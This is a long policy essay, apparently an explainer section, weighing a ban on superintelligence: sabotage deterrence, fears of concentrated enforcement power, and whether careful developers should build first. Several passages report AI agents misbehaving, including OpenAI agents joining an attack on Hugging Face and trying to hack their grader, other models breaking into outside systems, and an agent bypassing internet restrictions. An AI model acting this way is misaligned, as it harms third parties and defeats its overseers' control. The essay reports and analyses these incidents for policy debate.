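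### Sabotage in place of inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on fear of attack. They expect that if a state sees a rival seeking dominance through AI, it will sabotage the rival's project, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. If every government knows this, none has much reason to seek dominance that way. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

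The attacks would escalate, starting with spying. A government would then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run without the developer noticing, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the government could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it or threaten other targets. Developers could bury a data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

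The threat of sabotage would give a weak treaty a penalty that no council could veto. It could also improve checking, since a government that feared sabotage would have a reason to let inspectors show that its data centres were harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

A government still has to know what to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to disrupt it. Suppose 50 of a rival's 1,000 large data centres contain banned projects, and spies correctly flag 80% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. They would flag 40 sites with banned projects and 95 without. If the government attacked every flagged site, about 70% of the attacks would hit ordinary AI services. So sabotage needs good verification almost as much as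 a treaty does.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could start a war. If developers made their projects resistant to hackers, governments could threaten them only with missiles, and a government that fired missiles at a nuclear power's data centre would risk nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. But someone would have to verify that agreement too. Satellites can detect a bunker under construction but not better computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend stronger security to keep terrorists from stealing AI models, and some of the same measures would keep out foreign saboteurs.

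Past threats against nuclear programmes are not encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Smithson reports that Iraqi leaders then turned to biological weapons as an alternative. A government that lost a large data centre to sabotage might similarly move its AI work to smaller sites that are harder to find.

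## Would enforcing a ban require a dangerous concentration of power?

Dean Ball fears that a ban would require somebody to have the authority to search every data centre in the world for hidden AI projects and shut down anything suspicious. His argument, in thezvi's summary, is that somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless every country prevents it, so a ban has to be global to work. A global ban needs an organisation that can stop anyone, including governments. Ball thinks this organisation would have "essentially unchecked power", which he considers worse than the danger it would remove.

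The objection applies most strongly to an international agreement. The 2025 statement creates no organisation, and Congress, courts and voters could restrain the department in the Sanders bill.

Ball takes this danger more seriously than most of the others he raises. In the debate that Shapira transcribed, he said his nightmare was tyranny, more than losing the AI race to China. He imagines a small group controlling some "tool of violence", a middle class living off legal privileges, and a large underclass with little control over their lives. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, make this outcome "substantially likelier".

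### The power to say yes

A conditional ban also gives someone the power to lift it or grant exceptions. Ball warned Max Tegmark that if only approved researchers could work on superintelligence, the result might be "a global governmental cartel". Whoever granted approval would, in effect, own the technology. A permanent ban creates this problem only if it allows exceptions, which may partly explain why Ball objects to it less.

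Regulators don't normally own what they license. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, approves drugs that belong to competing companies. But American nuclear policy began much as Ball fears. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Private companies couldn't own the material until 1964, and the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split those jobs in 1974. The commission never became a tyranny, partly because Congress could abolish it, whereas a world body would have no legislature above it.

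Ball is less worried about a regulator with a narrow mandate. He told Tegmark that if the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each frontier model was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't support the law but wouldn't be "particularly concerned" about the outcome. He was more worried about a panel of interest groups that could also reject a model because it might eliminate jobs. So he objects partly to the breadth of a regulator's mandate, which a ban limited to superintelligence could keep narrow.

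### Trump and the "globalist scheme"

Donald Trump made a political version of the objection at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*).

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, had just called for binding safety measures. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted the United States and China to hold talks like those between the superpowers during the Cold War. Neither proposal requires a world authority, since countries can write binding measures into their own laws and two governments can talk without creating a new institution.

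Trump's alternative also concentrates power. According to Roytburg, he had posted earlier that month that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. He seemed to threaten AI companies with his administration's criminal and regulatory powers, and named Dario Amodei. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and held up the release of its Mythos model.

That episode supports conservative critics of the Sanders bill. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that politics would influence a cabinet department that decides which AI systems may proceed. A president could choose the department's head and might use the department to punish a company he disliked. The column also cites losses at Amtrak and the Postal Service, but concedes that they don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Those losses are even weaker evidence that it would abuse its power.

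Libertarians also worry about surveillance. People use AI chips for many purposes, including medical research and private conversations, so checking what the chips compute could expose their users' private information. Inspectors can track uranium without watching how anyone uses the electricity it produces.

How far this surveillance would reach depends on the trigger. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, calls the Sanders bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations a "hard computational ceiling". Few organisations can train a model using that much computation, so enforcing the pause wouldn't involve home computers. The bill's ban on possessing precursors is more worrying, because officials could find a downloaded model only by searching private machines.

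Supporters of a ban accept that light enforcement may not remain possible. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book If Anyone Builds It, argues that a ban today would not be very invasive because frontier AI needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity. But *Why a research ban?*, on the same site, concedes that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, enforcement would have to become "onerous" and would fail sooner. The site therefore calls for restricting research into more efficient methods, which would itself give governments more power over what scientists may study.

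### Global rules without a global ruler

In 1946 the United States proposed a body similar to the one Ball describes. Under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in most countries, but its inspectors can only report what they find. The agency's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. When North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, the agency could not force its way back in, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

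An inspection system can be global without having unchecked power, though North Korea's bomb shows that such a system may fail to stop a state from building weapons. A weak inspectorate also doesn't prevent states from using force. In June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The next day, Israel began a bombing campaign whose targets included Iranian nuclear sites. The agency had not ordered the attack and could not have stopped it.

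Aviation has global standards too, but national regulators enforce them. The Chinese and American regulators didn't need permission from a world body to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash in March 2019. China's regulator grounded it the next day, and the American regulator did so two days after that.

Rivals can also inspect each other. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and inspections continued until 2001. No central authority ran the treaty, and either side could leave, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

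The draft treaty on superintelligence falls between these examples and what Ball fears. The United States and China could each veto decisions, so neither would face an unchecked authority. But together they could approve bombing a data centre in a country that had never joined the treaty, and that country could reasonably call their authority unchecked.

Giving more countries a veto would protect outsiders but weaken the ban. If each country with a veto approved a justified order 90% of the time, independently of the others, 81% of such orders would pass with two veto holders and 35% with ten.

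### How many violations can a ban survive?

Simeon Campos replied to Ball that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. He also said the ban Ball imagined was far from the best available trade-off, meaning a better design could provide the same safety with less central power.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) supports Campos by listing technologies that people have largely given up, including human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, and advanced biological weapons. No world police force enforces these restrictions. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, a Chinese court jailed him for three years.

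The case supports Campos, since a national court punished He Jiankui and few scientists have wanted to copy him. But it also shows the limit of Campos's reply, because nobody stopped He Jiankui until he had broken the rules. The harm in his case was confined to a few children, while one violation of a ban on superintelligence might affect everyone.

Discussing biological weapons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball said that making sure nobody could build one with an open AI model would require "massive government intrusion into private life". He said that officials dealing with catastrophic risks have no 100% solutions, only "a series of 95% solutions".

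How reliably enforcers must stop each project depends on how many groups try to build superintelligence. If enforcers have a 95% chance of stopping each project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% with three projects and 64% with 20. To keep that overall chance at 5%, they would need a 98.3% chance of stopping each of three projects, or a 99.7% chance of stopping each of 20.

Campos's reply is strongest while only a few organisations can afford to build superintelligence. As the cost falls, more people could try to build it and enforcers would have less room for failure, which makes Ball's argument stronger.

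### Standards that countries adopt for themselves

Instead of a world body, Tegmark proposes national safety standards, which each country would require because it doesn't want to lose control of AI. He told Ball there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with tools it controls. The other is to release an uncontrollable superintelligence first, which he called a "suicide race". He expects Xi Jinping to stay out of the second, because the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it.

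As evidence, Tegmark said that Elon Musk had warned senior Chinese officials about this in 2023, and that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The timing doesn't fit, because Musk visited Beijing at the end of May, after China had published draft rules on generative AI in April and its rules on AI-generated media had taken effect in January.

His broader argument depends on what governments believe. In the high-risk game between the United States and China, each has a selfish reason to pass its own ban once it expects the other to hold back. In the low-risk game, the two countries would need an agreement to support their national laws.

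Drug regulation shows another weakness. Tegmark said that thalidomide, a sedative, had left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected babies worldwide, and American officials recorded fewer than 20 cases because the FDA had refused to approve the drug. The accurate history supports his case better, since a national regulator protected its own people while other countries sold the drug. But a national regulator couldn't protect its people from a superintelligence that escaped in another country.

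### If somebody builds it and keeps control

Superintelligence could concentrate power even without a ban. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes Guterres's warning of an "extraordinary transfer of power away from government" to a few companies and individuals. A company that controlled a superintelligence could plan better than its competitors, regulators and perhaps armies.

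A state with superintelligence could be even more dangerous. Rulers today need soldiers, tax collectors and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. A government whose AI did their jobs would need fewer people to cooperate. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that new laws alone couldn't control an executive branch with superintelligence, so legislatures and courts would need their own AI to oversee it. That might work if all three branches got comparable systems at about the same time, but the executive would have little reason to wait for the other two.

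Other countries could lose their independence too. *the perpetual technological cage* predicts that the first countries to build superintelligence would stop everyone else from building it, by force if necessary, much as the first nuclear powers tried to limit the spread of the bomb. It argues that this monopoly would be worse than the nuclear one because it would "limit the means of invention itself". If that is right, failing to pass a ban might lead to the unchecked authority Ball fears.

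Ball acknowledges this danger. He told Wiblin that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem", and compared the situation to South Korea's, where by his rough figures about 30 families own companies that produce 60% of national output. His preferred remedy is to spread AI widely through open models that anyone can run. He thinks regulation could harm these models, though he isn't sure.

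The remedy of open models may not work for superintelligence. Ball himself struggles to see why a company would spend $10 billion training a model and then give it away, and he admits that open models might turn out to be a terrible idea. They would disperse power but also give far more people a chance to misuse the system or lose control of it.

Ban supporters would rather nobody had this power. The treaties that *If Anyone Builds It* advocates would stop both governments and companies from building superintelligence. That answers Ball's worry about a cartel while the ban lasts, but a conditional ban still needs a rule for who may build first when it ends.

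### Weighing one danger against the other

Tegmark and Ball never gave probabilities for both AI takeover and permanent tyranny. When the host of their debate asked Ball for his probability of doom, Tegmark asked whether a "permanent 1984" would count as doom. Ball's answer of about 0.01% covered only AI taking over and killing large numbers of people. He called other bad outcomes "way more plausible" but gave no figure for them.

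A simple calculation shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose that without a ban, someone will certainly build superintelligence, and that losing control of it means extinction. Assume also that if people keep control, the owner has a one-in-ten chance of seizing lasting power, and that a ban halves the chance that anyone builds superintelligence but might let its enforcers become tyrants. If extinction and lasting tyranny are equally bad, the ban is worthwhile only if the chance of its enforcers becoming tyrants is below the figure in the last column.

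| Chance of losing control without a ban | Chance that the owner seizes power | Highest acceptable chance of tyranny by the enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ball) | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% | 14% |
| 90% (Tegmark) | 1% | 45.5% |

Even with Ball's tiny estimate of the risk from AI itself, the ban could be worthwhile because it might prevent tyranny by the owner. But if only one owner in 100 would seize power, Ball's limit falls to about 0.5%, while the limit in the middle row falls only to 10.4%. Nobody has good evidence for the one-in-ten figure or for the chance that enforcers would become tyrants. Nuclear, drug and aviation regulators haven't seized power, but they can't bomb another country's data centres, as a ban's enforcers might be able to.

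The calculation also treats the two kinds of tyranny as separate, when one could lead to the other. Enforcers who seized power could exempt themselves from the ban and build superintelligence to stay in power. This would be much easier if the ban had gathered the world's AI chips in the enforcers' own data centres than if the chips had been destroyed, or switched off and left with their owners.

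## Is it safer to let careful developers build superintelligence first?

Someone who distrusts the enforcers of a ban might prefer to leave superintelligence to private companies and hope that a careful one finishes first. Supporters of the responsible-builder-first argument would act on this hope. They believe superintelligence is coming anyway, so the people who worry about it most should be among those building it.

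The argument is older than most of the companies that rely on it, and people who doubted the existing companies have repeatedly founded new competitors. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, with more emphasis on safety. Musk, who by then distrusted OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

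### What the developers have written

Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet" in its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document about how its models should behave. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top". A company that builds AI carefully can publish its safety methods, attract the best recruits and push its rivals to copy it, making the whole industry safer than if the company didn't exist. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but accepts that it works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also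 accelerates the field".

*The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, gives another reason for staying near the frontier, a technical one. It argues that Anthropic's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. It treats staying close to the frontier, within "potentially very demanding" safety constraints, as perhaps the top priority until AI can do much of the research.

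OpenAI once drew a different conclusion from similar worries, promising in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman instead call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They favour many successful companies over a race with one winner, and say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

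Microsoft describes a more limited goal. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote in November 2025 that he wanted "humanist superintelligence", which would stay within set limits and work on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. A system that beat every doctor at diagnosis but could do little else wouldn't be superintelligence under the 2025 statement's definition, so a ban that used that definition might allow much of what Microsoft says it wants.

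### A careful developer joins the race

The argument depends on five claims: that somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one company does; that some developers are more careful than others; that a careful developer can take or keep the lead; that the lead gives it time for safety work or influence over its rivals; and that its entry doesn't speed up the race much.

Suppose a superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless developer builds it and a 20% chance if a careful one does. If a careful developer joins a race among careless ones and has a 40% chance of finishing first, the risk falls from 30% to 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30%, or 26%, before counting any added race pressure. Joining therefore helps only if that pressure raises the overall risk by less than 4 percentage points.

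The benefit shrinks quickly if the careful developer isn't much more careful than the others. If its risk were 28% instead of 20%, joining would cut the overall risk by only 0.8 percentage points, and a little extra haste could cancel that.

A new competitor can also make superintelligence arrive sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. If that research lowers everybody's risk by 10% a year, building superintelligence about 16 months sooner would cancel the 4-point gain. If it lowers the risk by 25% a year, building it six months sooner would cancel the gain.

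Even if the careful developer were perfectly safe, the overall risk in this example would be 18%, because a careless one would still finish first 60% of the time. Amodei's version of the argument, which relies on influence, is therefore better than one that relies on the careful developer finishing first. If the careful developer persuaded its rivals by example to cut their risk from 30% to 25%, the overall risk would fall from 26% to 23%.

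### Does the argument show that a ban would fail?

The example compares a race that includes a careful developer with one that doesn't. It leaves out the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, because the argument rests on the assumption that somebody will. So it can justify one company's decision to keep working while others do, but it can't show that a law stopping all of them would fail.

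A ban that only careful developers were sure to obey would still be safer than the race, which carries a 26% risk, if the ban had more than about a 13% chance of also stopping careless developers. A developer who thinks the chance is lower needs independent reasons, such as China's likely behaviour or the difficulty of checking small computing sites.

According to Axios, Amodei wrote in January that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Whether it is inevitable depends partly on people like him. A ban would be much more likely to pass if the heads of the leading companies told Congress that they would support one. Instead, each company that calls a halt impossible gives the others a reason to continue. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* lists questions in dispute, including how inevitable racing is and whether Anthropic is prepared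 for a pause of ten years or more.

Two of Amodei's objections, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would apply even if a ban could work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, to separate these objections from his worry about authoritarian states. thezvi presumes he wouldn't. If that's right, Amodei's opposition to a pause doesn't depend on rivals, and he needs to make a much fuller case that AI can be made safe. thezvi found no explanation of that belief in Amodei's essay.

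### Which developers are the careful ones?

Events in the summer of 2026 weakened the claim that some developers are much more careful than others. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, and Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

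Supporters of a ban conclude that none of the leading companies can be trusted to contain its models. Sanders's office pointed out that several companies had said they would pause if their technology became hard to operate safely. The office added, according to MeriTalk, that none had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words".

That was at least partly unfair to OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the company had paused training on Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. But the release came on the day Sanders announced his bill, so he could reasonably doubt how much had changed.

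Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, draws a different lesson from the same incident. He wants every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them, and thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure. He says the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

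The number of incidents is a poor measure of care, since a company that looks harder for failures will find more. Even so, Anthropic's record doesn't show the gap that the 20% and 30% in the example assume. If the most safety-conscious developers also lose control of models during tests, the case for letting them go first depends more on how they respond to those failures.

### What happened to the promises to stop

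Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models. A revised policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change follows from the responsible-builder-first argument. If a careless rival is close behind, a careful developer that stops just gives the rival the lead. But the same reasoning makes restraint least likely when the race is closest, which is when haste is most dangerous. Ban supporters can fairly cite the change as evidence that a company will keep its promise only until doing so hurts the company, and that only a law binding its rivals too could make the promise last.

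In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This commitment is compatible with the revised policy, since a company can lack adequate safeguards for one model and still think that safe AI is possible, but it is much harder to test. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice in time. OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence has the same weakness, because OpenAI itself would judge whether people were about to lose control.

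The companies have nevertheless slowed down several times without a law. In late September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

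Developers can cite these decisions as proof that a company will give up revenue for safety. Critics can reply that both decisions came after something had gone wrong, and that developers might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Both sides are right. The pauses also undermine the common excuse that competition forces every company to keep going every week, since OpenAI could stop its most important work for a time and remain a leading company.

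### How much time can a lead buy?

For its next model, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary. The extra time helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

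That is some evidence that time is useful, but the company's lead may not be long enough to provide it. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of his essay, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses half its lead. In September, though, Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and no developer has a lead that long. On his figures, a careful company can't get the time it needs by pulling ahead and then slowing down, so the time has to come from an agreement or a law.

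*Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* describes Anthropic's strategy as securing a lead over China, perhaps slowing down briefly near dangerous capability levels, then building superintelligence and using it to solve other problems. The evidence suggests that any slowdown would be brief.

Outsiders can't easily confirm even the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. On 26 October, Anthropic had also told prospective investors about a delay of "more than a month", five weeks before it announced the delay as a safety measure. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing models it had already trained. It launched two on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

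Not all of Anthropic's rivals waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Release dates don't show how fast Google was training its next model, but they give Anthropic little reason to think its example had slowed a major competitor.

Anthropic has had more success in spreading practices that require less sacrifice. Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access the same day Amodei proposed it. This is how Amodei says the Race to the Top works. However, thezvi reports that the companies have withheld some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. He also argues that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices, and that safer practices don't justify the race to superintelligence if even the best of them are inadequate.

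### Slowing down without a ban

Amodei's September essay tries to keep the benefits of careful building while admitting that competition has become too fast. He gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company and check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
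2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law, including competition law, makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about today's dangers. He compares studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine".

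That is a good reply to anyone who wanted a pause in 2023, but it weakens another part of the developers' case. If existing models give safety researchers enough to study for a year or two, those researchers don't need a stronger model yet. Staying at the frontier could then mean keeping today's models and studying them, which a ban on superintelligence would allow.

The plan also makes it harder to argue that a domestic ban is infeasible. Amodei says that embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise about pace. Evaluators who can tell whether a company is keeping to a speed limit could also tell whether it is training a model it has agreed not to train. The remaining feasibility objection is mostly about other countries, and if they refuse to slow down, it applies to a strict speed limit too.

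Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and by the next day had said that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about a model that is dangerous inside the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors, but The Indian Express also quotes him as wanting to "accelerate and spread" AI's benefits.

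ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own Muse models over safety and security. A company that can judge when to delay may not need anyone else to slow it down. But regulators can't infer from his example what a less careful company would do with a similar model, and someone still has to decide whether Meta is careful.

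Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast the race should go, particularly while that company prepares to sell shares and tells investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan column, goes further and claims that the outside evaluators would come from a movement that Amodei and his associates control. Its evidence is mainly funding and personal ties, which justify strict conflict-of-interest rules but don't show that the evaluators' findings would be false.

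### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to an NDTV Profit report that month.

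Amodei welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. By his theory it is a success, because within three weeks a company's main competitors endorsed a practice it had adopted on its own. Supporters of a ban see the accord as companies promising to police themselves. Those reports describe no limit on how capable a model may become and no requirement that anyone stop training one.

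Meta signed the accord two weeks after Zuckerberg played down the need for an industry-wide slowdown, which suggests the accord required little of a company that didn't want to slow down. An auditor might still discover a dangerous practice, but the company could ignore the finding without breaking the law.

### A speed limit that resembles a conditional ban

By 30 November, Amodei wanted Congress to act. His five principles for a law include risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, mandatory outside tests, embedded evaluators, and the waiting period before new models help build their successors. He would also let the government block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the fifth principle as a set of safety thresholds that companies must meet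 before advancing their models.

This is closer to a conditional ban than Amodei's rejection of a pause suggests. A law that forbids a company to pass some level of capability until it meets a safety standard is a conditional ban on everything above that level. OpenAI similarly proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each new threshold. Before the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI also says that "society must answer" the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is close to the 2025 statement's demand for public buy-in.

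The two plans differ in who would enforce the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role, while Anthropic's relies on law. Without a penalty, OpenAI's thresholds would have the same weakness as the White House accord.

Much also depends on who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an agency examines ten models and finds that five are acceptably safe, one is dangerous and four could be either. The agency would block one model if it had to show that a model is dangerous, but five if developers had to show that their models are safe. The blocking power Amodei proposes sounds like the first rule and his safety thresholds sound more like the second, so the strictness of his plan would depend on how Congress combined them.

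Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think most cases would be unclear. According to Common Dreams, they argued that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so reviewing models one at a time would give companies "a stamp of approval" while they continued to act dangerously. This is a serious objection to the plan under the first rule, but under the second it is a reason to expect few approvals.

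Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, objected that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, and that the waiting periods would let the industry come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Sanders compared the plan to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. The comparison holds only if continued development is certain to end in disaster and it is possible to stop. He and Amodei disagree on both points.

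Accelerationists, on the other side of the debate, also criticized the plan. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expected the rules to protect large companies from competition, because only they could afford to comply. Both complaints apply at least as strongly to the Sanders bill, whose department would have wider powers.

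### What developers say about a ban itself

The companies have said little about the bill that would stop their most advanced work. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026) reported two days after the announcement that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI firms had not commented. Sanders and Casar unveiled the full bill on 23 September. Hours later, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, and urged governments to agree on global safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported both events but didn't quote either man responding to the bill. OpenAI's November post doesn't mention the bill.

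Amodei has given the clearest answer of any leading developer by rejecting any stop or pause. His answer addresses a halt to AI development as a whole, so it applies much more directly to the Act's pause than to a ban on superintelligence alone. In his January essay, he also said that governments should "intervene as surgically as possible". A ban limited to superintelligence might meet that standard if lawmakers could define it well, but Amodei has not said whether he would accept one.

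Not all of his employees are as wary of restraint. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He treats restraint on capabilities as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety and better evaluation of risk.

The bills that AI companies support may be better evidence of their positions than their essays. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but complained that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock didn't believe that Anthropic had backed such a weak bill by accident.

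Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. According to thezvi, he also wants federal law to leave states largely free to adopt stricter rules, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Those positions contradict the October draft, at least on state laws, so either Anthropic has changed its position or its lobbyists and chief executive disagree.

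To find out, Bullock suggested writing the strong federal bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. Congress could build on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to Scripps News, it would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.
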